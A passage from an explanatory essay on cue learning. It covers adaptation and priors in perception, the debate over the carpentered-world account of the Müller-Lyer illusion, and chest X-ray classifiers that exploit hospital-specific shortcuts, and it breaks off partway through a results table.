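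This is puzzling, because a chick should show an aftereffect only if it has first adapted. Rossi suspects that methods designed for adults give misleading results with chicks, which grow quickly and whose senses and movements adjust only a little. He also mentions an earlier finding of both adaptation and aftereffects on the eighth day. Chicks therefore seem to recalibrate slowly and incompletely, so a short experiment could easily miss the change.

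### What it takes to recalibrate

To discover that a cue is misleading, an agent needs other evidence about the cause. This evidence came from touch in the experiments with discs, and from seeing a finger land in the wrong place in the experiments with prisms. Burge, Girshick and Banks argue in *Visual–Haptic Adaptation Is Determined by Relative Reliability* (2010) that vision and touch adjust to each other according to their reliability, so that the less reliable sense changes more. They disagree with the view, held by philosophers and psychologists since George Berkeley in 1709, that touch has a special role in teaching vision.

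The other evidence can even come from looking alone. In *Immediate correction and adaptation based on viewing a prismatically displaced scene*, Rock, Goldberg and Mack had people look at a room through prisms without moving or seeing their own bodies. Objects immediately seemed closer to their true direction than the optics implied, and people adapted substantially after viewing the room briefly.

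More evidence can lead to slower learning, as an experiment by Adams, Kerrigan and Graf showed. Each training block had 112 trials. The 30° shift put sight and touch in conflict for only four of the 24 directions of shading, so the researchers presented those four twice as often as the others. In each trial, participants explored a scene of four objects for at least seven seconds, then judged one object by sight and finally touched it. Eleven people saw the objects with one eye throughout, so the shading could mislead them until they touched the shape. Another eleven did the same training with both eyes, and the slight difference between the two images revealed the true shape from the start.

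The people who used one eye learned within the first day. Those who used both eyes showed no significant change until the last test of the second day. They had two sources of evidence against their assumption, but the stronger cue determined the shape they saw each time before the assumption could cause a mistake.

Another ten participants used no touch. They followed a green dot that retraced an earlier participant's recorded finger movements, and an object appeared in depth only while the dot was on it. They too saw a shape one way and then had to see it another way, and they learned as much as those who had touched the objects while viewing them with one eye. The researchers call this change in perception the "oops" factor. On this account, touch is useful in everyday life because people usually see an object before they pick it up, so a wrong impression has time to form. An agent that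 always has a better cue available may never correct its use of the poorer one.

The error also has to be traceable to the cue. In *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes*, people pointed in a virtual-reality display that rotated the image of their movement by unpredictable amounts. They recalibrated in proportion to the part of the error they attributed to themselves, not its total size. This makes sense, because people have no reason to change how they point if the display caused the error. *Visual Feedback Modulates Aftereffects and Electrophysiological Markers of Prism Adaptation* reports stronger aftereffects when people saw their hand directly than when they saw its position only indirectly. A pilot in cloud can check the inner ear against the instruments, but the inner ear's error is too inconsistent for the pilot to learn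 to correct it.

The amount of exposure needed depends on what has to change. In *Reweighting visual cues by touch* (van Beers, van Mierlo and colleagues, 2011), people aligned an object with a slanted surface. One-eyed and two-eyed cues to the slant sometimes disagreed, and contact with the surface confirmed one or the other. After 52 trials in which the cues disagreed, the weight people gave the confirmed cue had risen by 0.18 on average. If people weighted cues by reliability alone, this weight would not have changed, because the contact showed which cue was right, not how variable it was.

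Some priors change through exposure alone. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment on the prior that motion is slow, which may affect how fast a faint pattern seems to move. For five days, people judged the direction of moving lines without being told whether they were right. One group trained with lines moving at 4° per second and the other at 8°, and both took tests at the slower speed. At first, both groups too often saw faint lines as moving perpendicular to their length, as the prior predicts. In the group that trained with the faster lines, this error shrank and then reversed after three days, with part of each day's learning lasting until the next.

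These participants learned without anyone correcting them, so correction is not always necessary. The moving lines may have provided enough evidence of their speed, whereas a shaded disc provides no evidence of where the light is. Some features of an environment also take longer to learn than others. In a game in which people had to catch a virtual coin, they learned its average landing point sooner than how widely the landing points were spread.

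### Learning a new cue

People can also start to use a previously uninformative cue, a process called cue recruitment. The experimenter pairs an arbitrary signal with a cue that people already trust, then removes the trusted cue. If the arbitrary signal now affects what people see, they have recruited it.

The usual demonstration uses a rotating Necker cube, a drawing of a wire cube that can seem to turn in either direction. Seriès and Seitz report that after people have encountered an unrelated signal paired with one direction, that signal can determine which way the cube appears to turn. In terms of Bayes' rule, the signal now changes the odds of each direction, as red did for ripe fruit.

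During this kind of training, the trusted cue makes the direction clear, so viewers have no mistake to correct. Errors may therefore matter more for changing an old expectation than for learning a new cue. Recruitment also leaves viewers vulnerable to error when the environment changes again, because the experimenter invented the pairing and the new cue has no validity outside the laboratory.

People can also learn to trust a familiar cue less. An oval image may come from a circle seen at an angle or from an oval seen face on. People tend to assume the object is a circle, so they see it as slanted. In a study by David Knill that Seriès and Seitz describe, participants who saw a long series of ellipses of random proportions gradually changed how they judged slant. They gave less weight to the outline, a cue that depends on objects being regular, and more to the difference between the two eyes'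 images. According to *Orientation-specific learning of the prior assumption for 3D slant perception*, however, this learning is specific to orientation, so people do not learn from it that objects in general have become less regular.

### Switching between stored expectations

An agent that moves between two environments would do better to keep a separate expectation for each than to relearn one every time, but it then has to recognise which environment it is in. Kerrigan and Adams (2013), in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, used the colour of the light to indicate the environment. Their participants learned that red light came from roughly overhead and green light from a direction 10° away. They learned more when red and green trials were mixed unpredictably than when all the trials of one colour came first.

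Colour does not always help people learn separate expectations. In another experiment that Seriès and Seitz review, people judged the direction of faint moving dots, which were either red or green. Dots of one colour moved mostly in two directions, while dots of the other moved equally often in all directions. People learned a single blend of the two patterns and applied it to both colours. Their judgements were biased towards the two common directions whatever the colour, and when they thought they had seen dots but none had appeared, they usually reported one of those directions. In a second version, the directions that were common for one colour were rare for the other, so every direction was equally common overall. Some participants formed a separate expectation for each colour, but only in this version.

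The patterns in the second version were more complicated, so complexity was not the obstacle. Seriès and Seitz suggest that forming a new expectation takes effort, and that people may prefer to assume that similar objects behave alike until the difference is large. The blend was roughly right for both colours in the first version, but it was useless in the second because it favoured no direction.

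They also distinguish expectations that belong to one context from those that apply everywhere, and suggest that long practice can turn the first kind into the second. A visitor from the continent can soon learn to expect traffic from the right in Britain, and will still look the correct way at home. After many thousands of crossings in Britain, the same person may look the wrong way at home.

Often no colour or border marks the change, and the agent has to infer it from the size of its own errors. *How relevant is the prior?* (Meijer, Barumerli and Baumgartner, 2025) analysed how 29 people did this in an experiment that other researchers published in 2017. Participants followed a sequence of sounds with matching visual signals along a semicircle. The locations varied around a central point with a standard deviation of 10° or 20°. At each step, the central point had a 15% chance of jumping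 to a random place on the semicircle. The sequence stopped without warning, and participants then indicated where they expected the next signal. They knew that jumps occurred and had practised beforehand.

The best prediction is a compromise between the latest signal and the earlier average, unless the central point has just jumped, in which case the earlier average is irrelevant. A Bayesian observer therefore multiplies two quantities to find the weight of the old average:

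weight of the old average = its reliability relative to the new signal × the probability that no jump has occurred

If the scatter is 10° and four signals have arrived since the last jump, their average has a standard error of 5°, which gives it a relative reliability of 0.8.

| Distance of the new signal from the old average | Probability that no jump occurred | Weight of the old average | Prediction moves by |
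|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.96 | 0.77 | 2° |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.40 | 18° |
| 50° | 0.002 | 0.002 | 50° |

The participants broadly did the same, combining old and new evidence when the difference was small and relying less on the old average as the difference grew. But they relied on the old average less than an ideal observer would. The best-fitting model gave each person a lower initial probability that the old average still applied, as if they believed that jumps were more frequent than they were. In the example, an observer who expects a jump 30% of the time gives the old average a weight of 0.23 after a signal 30° away, and moves the prediction by 23° instead of 18°. The journal's reviewers considered the evidence solid but the sample small.

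The participants relied too little on a prior, which is the opposite of the error Hess's chicks made. The task probably encouraged this, since they had been warned about the jumps and one came about every seven signals. Someone who adjusts this readily will react to noise when the environment is steady, but will need fewer observations to recover when it changes.

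## The Müller-Lyer illusion and the built environment

A day or two of training can change where adults assume light comes from, so growing up in a particular kind of place might affect how a person sees for life. For decades, the best-known evidence for this was a drawing of two lines that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. The lines are equally long, but one ends in arrowheads, with fins that fold back over the line, and the other ends in tails, with fins that spread away from it. To most people who see the drawing in a textbook, the line with tails looks longer, even after they measure both.

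### Reading fins as corners

In 1963, the psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the visual system interprets each line and its fins as a corner seen in depth. The far corner of a room looks like a line with tails, because the edges of the ceiling and floor spread away from it. The near corner of a building seen from outside looks like a line with arrowheads. If two edges have equally long images, the more distant one must be longer in proportion to its distance. A visual system that takes the line with tails to be 20% further away will therefore see it as 20% longer.

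The carpentered-world hypothesis adds that people learn this interpretation by growing up among right-angled buildings and furniture. The fins are the cue and the distance of the edge is the cause. A drawing on a flat page produces a cue-cause shift, because both lines are the same distance away whichever fins they have. If the hypothesis is correct, people with the least experience of such surroundings should judge the drawing most accurately.

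The psychologists Marshall Segall and Donald Campbell and the anthropologist Melville Herskovits tested this in a six-year project, publishing their results in 1963 and 1966. They recruited nearly 2,000 people in Africa, the Philippines, Australia and the United States. Ethnographers who already knew the communities ran the tests from a 70-page booklet. Participants saw 12 versions of the drawing with different line lengths and said which line was longer. The lines were red and the fins black, with a gap between them, to make clear which part to judge.

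McCauley and Henrich summarise results for 17 societies in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (2006). They express the strength of the illusion as the percentage by which the line with arrowheads must be longer before people are equally likely to pick either line as the longer one. This was 19% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, but 1% for adult San hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert and zero for Suku children in the Congo. The Evanston sample differed significantly from every other sample, including Europeans in Johannesburg. Johannesburg was also a modern city full of right angles, so carpentered surroundings cannot explain all of the variation.

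McCauley and Henrich used these results against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued that perception is largely unaffected by what people believe. His favourite evidence was that knowing the two lines are equal does not make them look equal. If he was right, scientists with rival theories could still agree on what they observe. McCauley and Henrich accept that knowledge does not immediately remove the illusion, but they argue that a person's upbringing determines whether they see it at all, and they suspect that most people in history did not.

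They also infer that the environment has most of its effect by the age of 11, because children's scores correlated with adults' at 0.81 across societies. In several societies, far more men than women had worked in towns or mines, yet the two sexes had similar scores, which suggests that experience in adulthood matters little. But the correlation could also arise if an interpreter or tester at one site influenced the answers of children and adults alike.

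In 2010, Henrich and colleagues used the Müller-Lyer illusion as the leading example in an influential paper arguing that psychologists rely too heavily on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies.

### Fish, hillsides and dots

In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that the illusion is not a product of culture. They mainly dispute the claim that visual experience peculiar to some societies creates the illusion. They think many of their arguments also count against the weaker claim that experience strengthens or weakens an illusion people would have anyway, but the arguments vary in how much they rule out.

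Many animals see the illusion. In a 2020 experiment, Santacà and Agrillo rewarded guppies with food for swimming to the longer of two lines, then showed them two equal lines, one with arrowheads and one with tails. The guppies chose the line with tails. They had grown up in a large tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, so they might have seen the tank's inside corners but never an outside corner. If they had learned from inside corners alone, only tails should have misled them. Yet they also made the expected error when a plain line was paired with a line that had either arrowheads or tails.

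Researchers have also found the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys, horses and bearded dragons, and in the behaviour of ants and flies. But *The brain creates illusions not just for us* reports that the drawing did not deceive bamboo sharks, and *What can fish brains tell us about visual perception?* suggests that sharks and their relatives may differ in this respect from bony fish such as guppies. In *Truth is in the eye of the beholder* (2018), Keep, Zulch and Wilkinson found that dogs seemed to see the illusion, but control trials undermined that interpretation. Amir and Firestone point out that these dogs were British pets, so they should have been especially likely to see the illusion if carpentry caused it.

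The animal experiments refute the idea that the illusion requires human culture. They don't establish whether animals learn it, since even the guppies could have learned something from plants and gravel. They also don't show that people in all societies see the illusion equally strongly.

Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image–source relationships*, looked for the cue in photographs of grass, trees and gentle slopes, using a laser scanner to measure the distance to every point. They searched the photographs for places that matched a line with arrowheads or tails, then calculated the length of the physical object or gap behind each match. Objects and gaps were more likely to be long when the match had tails. The link between tails and greater length therefore exists without buildings, and it was no stronger in scenes that included them.

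This result is a problem for any theory in which Western surroundings contain a cue that other surroundings lack, whether the cue comes from carpentry or from perspective in art. Many of the sites that Segall's team studied had hills and grass. But the result does not rule out learning within a lifetime, because a child could learn the link from grass and trees. Henrich and colleagues cited the result in 2022 as evidence that vision adjusts to its surroundings. Amir and Firestone think it at least as likely that the link became built into vision during evolution, and they do not claim that the link causes the illusion.

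The illusion also occurs without straight lines. Müller-Lyer noticed that semicircles can replace the fins, and nine dots in three groups are enough to make equal distances look unequal. Another version compares the distance between the noses of two people facing each other with the same distance for two people facing away from each other. Dots and noses do not look much like the corners of a room, so these versions count against Gregory's explanation, but they would not refute a theory of cultural variation that did not depend on angles. If carpentry does cause the illusion, people who are immune to the standard drawing should presumably be immune to the faces as well, which researchers could test.

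One alternative explanation assumes nothing about corners. According to *The Muller-Lyer illusion explained and its theoretical importance reconsidered* (1996), the eye and the later stages of vision lose precise information about position, so the brain has to use a weighted average of what lies in each region. This averaging would shift the apparent ends of a line inwards if it has arrowheads and outwards if it has tails. If each end of a 100-millimetre line shifted by 5 millimetres, the line would look 90 millimetres long with arrowheads and 110 millimetres long with tails, which is 22% longer.

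Computer models give this kind of explanation some support. Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013), in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, trained a model of the visual system to classify lines as short or long. The model made the same error as people. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* notes that the error grew as the fins became more sharply angled, as it does in people. If the illusion arises this way, it is a side effect of coarse measurement rather than of a learned cue that later fails.

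### Touch and restored sight

The illusion also occurs by touch. In 1992, Suzuki and Arashida asked blindfolded people to trace raised versions of the figure on braille paper with an index finger. The line with arrowheads had to be 1.3 times as long as the line with tails before the two felt equal. When people looked at the figure instead, the ratio was 1.28, which was not significantly different. Later researchers found that people who are more susceptible to the illusion by sight also tend to be more susceptible by touch.

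Gregory's explanation does not work for touch. The corner of a room has fins in its image because the eye receives a flat projection of a solid scene, but a finger running along the corner receives no such projection. The match between 1.3 and 1.28 could still be a coincidence, since two mechanisms can produce errors of similar size. In the same study, the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines change the apparent size of objects between them, had ratios of 1.12 by touch and 1.07 by sight. The correlation between individuals' scores is better evidence of a shared cause.

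People blind from birth also make the error when they touch the figure, so it doesn't depend on picturing the figure, as sighted people might do while touching it. Two studies, from 1972 and 2002, compared people blind from birth with sighted people and with people who had lost their sight as adults, and found the illusion at least as strong in those blind from birth. *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in Ant Foraging* raises this as an objection to Howe and Purves too, since people blind from birth have never experienced the relation between images and the objects that produce them.

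Gregory studied a man who lost his sight in infancy and regained it through an operation about fifty years later. The man was largely free of such illusions, and Gregory said this had suggested his theory to him. The most direct test of learning comes from children who gain their sight late, and Gandhi, Kali and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, found the opposite in nine such children in India. The children were 8 to 16 years old and had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, which the children then covered with a patch for 48 hours. Shortly after the patch came off, all nine chose the line with tails as longer in every version of the drawing.

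The chance of all nine children giving the expected answer even once by guessing was 1 in 512. Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure crude, and the children's earlier vision uncertain. Amir and Firestone reply that nine out of nine is enough to show the illusion is present. They concede that some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark or notice a hand moving close to their eyes, but argue that such limited vision would not have been enough to learn about corners. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* reports that two more children with cataracts in both eyes were susceptible to the illusion four to six days after surgery.

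This is strong evidence that people do not need experience of seeing corners, or much visual experience of any kind, to have the illusion. Objections about the children's earlier sight do not affect the touch results, because some of the blind participants could not tell light from dark. However, choosing the longer of two lines does not measure the strength of the illusion. A child with an illusion of 3% and one with an illusion of 20% could give identical answers, so the study provides little evidence about whether surroundings affect its strength.

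Other findings suggest that experience can weaken the illusion. In nine of the 12 societies where Segall's team tested both age groups, adults were less susceptible than children. American children become less susceptible between the ages of 5 and 12, then somewhat more susceptible until about 20. If people acquired the illusion by learning about corners, they should become more susceptible between 5 and 12. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports a stronger illusion in children born with impaired vision than in other children. Among the impaired children, it was weaker in those who were older or had used aids such as magnifiers.

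### Problems with the historical data

None of this explains why Americans and San hunter-gatherers gave such different answers. Amir and Firestone argue that the differences between societies are unreliable, based partly on evidence older than Segall's project. The British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers tested people with a sliding box lid, which they adjusted until the two lines looked equal. In 1901 he reported a weaker illusion among Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait than among English people. But in 1905, with an improved device, he found the strongest illusion of all in the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle.

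McCauley and Henrich treated Rivers's work as confirming Segall's. When Amir and Firestone applied modern statistics to Rivers's tables, only 5 of 15 comparisons between groups were significant, and most of these involved two different versions of the device. One of the more reliable differences was that the Toda, who were pastoralists, had a weaker illusion than the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the same country. Later studies also conflict. A 1970 study in South Africa found that rural Xhosa people were more susceptible than urban ones, and about as susceptible as white students.

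Segall's team reported that many of their ethnographers relied on interpreters and could not be sure what participants had understood. One ethnographer came to expect certain answers and felt an urge to ask people to reconsider when they gave different ones. McCauley and Henrich argue that such problems cannot explain the results, because the African farming societies spoke many languages yet had similar scores, all well below the American ones. This is a reasonable defence against random translation errors, but it is less convincing against a bias that affected all the translated tests and none of those in Evanston.

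The team also excluded participants whose answers suggested confusion, including anyone who chose the line with tails every time. But someone who experienced the illusion very strongly would also choose that line every time. Comparing the sample sizes listed by Amir and Firestone with those in McCauley and Henrich's summary suggests that 188 of 208 people in Evanston remained in the analysis, but only 35 of 100 Zulu people. Segall's team acknowledged that including everyone would have brought the Zulu results closer to those of the Western samples.

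The link with carpentry is weaker still. The team measured the illusion carefully but had only one questionnaire about the surroundings at each site, which a single person filled in. They called the resulting estimates of rectangularity crude. The housing descriptions do not match the scores well:

| Sample | Strength of the illusion | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Evanston adults | 19% | Highly carpentered city |
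| Bété children, Ivory Coast | 3% | Rectangular houses, doors and windows |
| San adults, Kalahari | 1% | Semicircular windbreaks |
| Suku children, Congo | 0% | Almost perfectly rectangular houses |

The San fit the hypothesis, but the Suku and the Bété do not. Most Zulu people lived in round huts, yet they were slightly more susceptible than the average sample even after the exclusions. Amir and Firestone also cite South African gold miners, who experienced almost no illusion despite working among straight tracks and tunnels. The miners are a weaker objection because, under McCauley and Henrich's version of the hypothesis, entering a mine as an adult should make no difference.

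These flaws remove much of the support for the carpentered-world hypothesis, but some of the variation between samples may be real. Rivers thought that the groups he tested might be concentrating on different parts of the figure, and an experiment shows that this could affect how strongly people see the illusion. In *Testing day*, Mundy (2014) had people look for five minutes at large shapes made up of smaller ones and report either the large shapes or the small ones. Among the 306 participants, those who had attended to the large shapes then saw a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion than a control group, and those who had attended to the small ones saw a weaker one. Two societies could therefore differ because people habitually look at drawings in different ways, even if neither has learned anything about corners.

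### Rectangles or circles

Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* covers the case against the carpentered-world hypothesis. *Culture literally changes how we see the world*, an article in Science (Rogers, 2025), describes research on several illusions other than the Müller-Lyer among the Himba, a people of rural Namibia whose traditional villages consist mainly of round huts.

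The Coffer illusion is a pattern of lines that people can see as either rectangular panels or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants in the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first. The preprint suggests that exposure to right angles may shape how people see. It also warns that much of the evidence about vision comes from people, animals and machines surrounded by right angles, including animals in cages and aquariums. The guppies' tank also had corners, although they were transparent.

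The Coffer pattern produces a different kind of effect from the Müller-Lyer illusion. It contains the outlines of both rectangles and circles, so neither group is wrong, whereas anyone who sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal is wrong about their length. People can also report seeing both shapes in the Coffer pattern. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the American and British participants saw only rectangles, and 48% of the villagers saw only circles. Fewer than 2% of the villagers saw only rectangles, so about half apparently saw both.

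A choice between two percepts can also exaggerate a small difference in expectations. Suppose the pattern fits rectangles and circles equally well, and the visual system settles on whichever it considers more probable. If everyone in a city gives rectangles a prior probability of 55% and everyone in a village gives them 45%, all the city dwellers will see rectangles first and all the villagers will see circles first. The same ten-point difference would have a smaller effect on viewers who averaged two possibilities. If it applied to the chance that a line with tails is a distant corner, and a corner would be 20% longer than a flat line, these viewers would see the line as 11% longer in the city and 9% longer in the village. The figures of 97% and 96% show that the two groups differ consistently, but their expectations may still be close.

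Amir and Pitt (2026), in *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?*, distinguish cases in which culture privileges one mental process and leaves the alternatives intact, permanently prunes an unused alternative, produces a new process, or has no effect. The strong version of the carpentered-world hypothesis, that culture produces the Müller-Lyer illusion, is hard to reconcile with the results from newly sighted children. The Coffer results fit privileging better, at least for participants who saw both shapes. Those who saw only one might have lost the ability to see the other, or might not have noticed it. Researchers could find out by tracing the missing shape with a finger and asking whether the person can now see it.

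Researchers have also reported cultural differences in illusions that do involve an error. de Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues studied the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. The illusion was weaker in Himba than in English participants, so the Himba judged size more accurately. The researchers attribute this to the Himba's tendency to look at local details first, the same habit that weakened the Müller-Lyer illusion in Mundy's experiment.

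Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Amir and Firestone in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, comparing people in Britain and the United States, a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages on a wider set of illusions. They report profound differences, including in how people see the café wall illusion, in which offset rows of dark and light tiles make parallel lines look tilted. They also found differences in whether people perceive a partly hidden shape as complete. The café wall result is closer to the Müller-Lyer dispute than the Coffer result is, because the lines really are parallel. It counts against the broader view that culture affects only marginal parts of vision, but it does not refute the evidence from blind people and guppies, which concerns a different illusion.

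### Whether childhood is the critical period

The case for a critical period in childhood rests largely on Segall's data, in which children resembled the adults of their own society. If those measurements are unreliable, so is the inference. Comparing villages with towns does not establish a critical period either, because most people who live in a village also grew up in one. Besides seeing more right angles, people in towns are likely to have spent more time at school, looked at more printed pictures and taken more tests.

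Some evidence suggests that susceptibility to illusions can change later in life. Amir and Firestone discuss a 2012 study in which Himba adults from traditional villages who had visited a town even once experienced the Ebbinghaus illusion more strongly than those who had never been. The number of visits made no further difference, although it should have if people learn gradually from their surroundings. The visitors had chosen to go, some for health reasons, so they may have differed from their neighbours beforehand.

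People who have moved from villages to towns at different ages would provide a better test. If childhood is decisive, those who moved at 5 should resemble people born in the town, and those who moved at 25 should still see as villagers do, however long they have lived there. If current habits matter more, time since the move should predict the answers better than age at the move. Amir and Firestone recommend that future studies use testers who do not know the hypothesis, check translations by translating them back, decide in advance whom to exclude, and measure carpentry by a method other researchers can repeat. Without such a measure of carpentry, a difference between migrants and villagers could show that surroundings matter but not that right angles are the reason.

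## Chest X-ray classifiers at a new hospital

A chest X-ray classifier is usually a neural network that takes an image and produces a score for each disease. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that the scores agree better with recorded diagnoses. The training data are like the environment where a person grows up, except that researchers can choose every image, count what the data contain and change it. Developers then test the network on patients who were not in the training data. These patients usually come from the same hospital, so a good result does not show how well the network would do at another one.

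### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

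The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
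| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each performed significantly worse on X-rays from the other hospital than on X-rays from their own. Neither network performed significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate loss.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were tested separately. The combined AUC can be higher because in nearly three quarters of the pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from the NIH. Scoring every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all these pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC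 of 0.861.

The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but did not depend on them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanners, image processing and file compression could all leave traces that reveal the source.

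Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so recognizing the department could also help a network guess the diagnosis. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's stored images had light and dark reversed.

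To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. With the rates reversed, the scores were 0.849 and 0.683. The unequal rates had made signs of which hospital an X-ray came from predictive of pneumonia, but those signs were useless in Indiana.

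This experiment is the study's best evidence that networks use the hospital as a shortcut, because the first comparison mixes several causes. For example, the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, which raised the recorded rate. Combining the two hospitals' data did no apparent harm in Indiana, where the combined network scored highest of the three, but its score there was far below the 0.931 someone might have expected.

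The COVID-19 pandemic produced more extreme cases, because developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that identified the collection also identified the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that detectors trained on such data relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed at new hospitals. The team designed a network typical of dozens of published ones, then varied it to produce and audit hundreds more, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

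Researchers can look for such shortcuts in the data before training a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for a particular shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. The networks could tell COVID-19 images from the rest in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

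### What recent validation studies find

Recent classifiers often rank patients nearly as well at a new hospital as at the one where they were developed. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) lists AUCs of 0.91 at the original hospital and 0.90 elsewhere for a COVID-19 classifier that uses CT scans, and 0.95 and 0.91 for a prostate cancer detector. But the review covers only six studies, which differ in scan type and task.

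Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, show why good ranking is not enough. They trained two networks on NIH images, one with the design Zech and colleagues used and one with a newer design, the vision transformer. They tested both at the NIH, at Stanford Hospital in California and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

For the older design, the average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford across the eight findings that could be compared. Across ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas a program had extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made some mistakes.

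A classifier flags a condition only when its score passes a threshold, and the thresholds chosen at the NIH did not work at Stanford. The older network detected 42% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, or about one of 121. For enlarged hearts, the rate fell from 41% to 14%. Yet the network's AUC at Stanford was above 0.82 for both conditions. AUC depends only on the order in which the scores rank patients. If every score drops by the same amount, the order and the AUC stay the same, but few patients still reach the threshold.

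The errors also varied by finding. The vision transformer detected 70% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, at Stanford and 50% at the NIH. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) reports a validation for a planned trial, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.96 for six findings on X-rays from outside the training data. The system detected every collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, but only 55% of atelectasis cases.

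Many developers now start from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on extensive data and then adapted to particular tasks. Broader training might protect these models from some shifts, but *From Adults to Children* (2026) reports that it is still poorly understood how they behave when moved from adults' X-rays to children's.

### Why training settles on a shortcut

Training minimises a loss, which measures how poorly the network's probabilities fit the labels. The loss for one image is usually −log(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss does not depend on how the network arrived at p, so a metal token in the X-ray reduces it as much as a shadow on the lung does if both predict the label equally well.

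Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain how training can then stall before the network learns the signs of disease. Suppose that a token agrees with the diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 training images, while a subtle shadow agrees with it in all of them:

1. At the start, the network gives each label a probability of 0.5. Each image pushes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, so the total push towards using the shadow is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500.
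2. The token looks the same in every image and is easy to detect, so the network learns it first and comes to trust it 95% of the time.
3. The 950 images that fit the token now have p = 0.95 and contribute 0.05 each, while the 50 exceptions have p = 0.05 and contribute 0.95 each. The total push towards the shadow has fallen from 500 to 95.
4. Half of that push comes from the 50 exceptions. A large network can memorise these individually, and then it has little reason left to learn the shadow.

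A lack of mistakes also slowed learning in the people who explored shaded discs with both eyes open.

A network can rely on a shortcut even when the signs of disease are perfectly reliable and equally easy to find. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, trained on data in which both the true sign and the shortcut always indicate the correct label. With enough training, the weight of each feature becomes proportional to its size in the input. A shortcut twice as large as the true sign also gets twice the weight, so it contributes four times as much to the score and determines the result whenever the two disagree.

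Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the reliability of a shortcut directly in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a faint texture over photographs of ten kinds of object. During training, the texture matched the object's category with a probability the researchers set. They then tested the classifiers on conflicting images, in which the texture belonged to a different category.

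| Texture matched the object in training | Correct on new matching images | Correct on conflicting images | Answered by texture on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58% | 57% | 5% |
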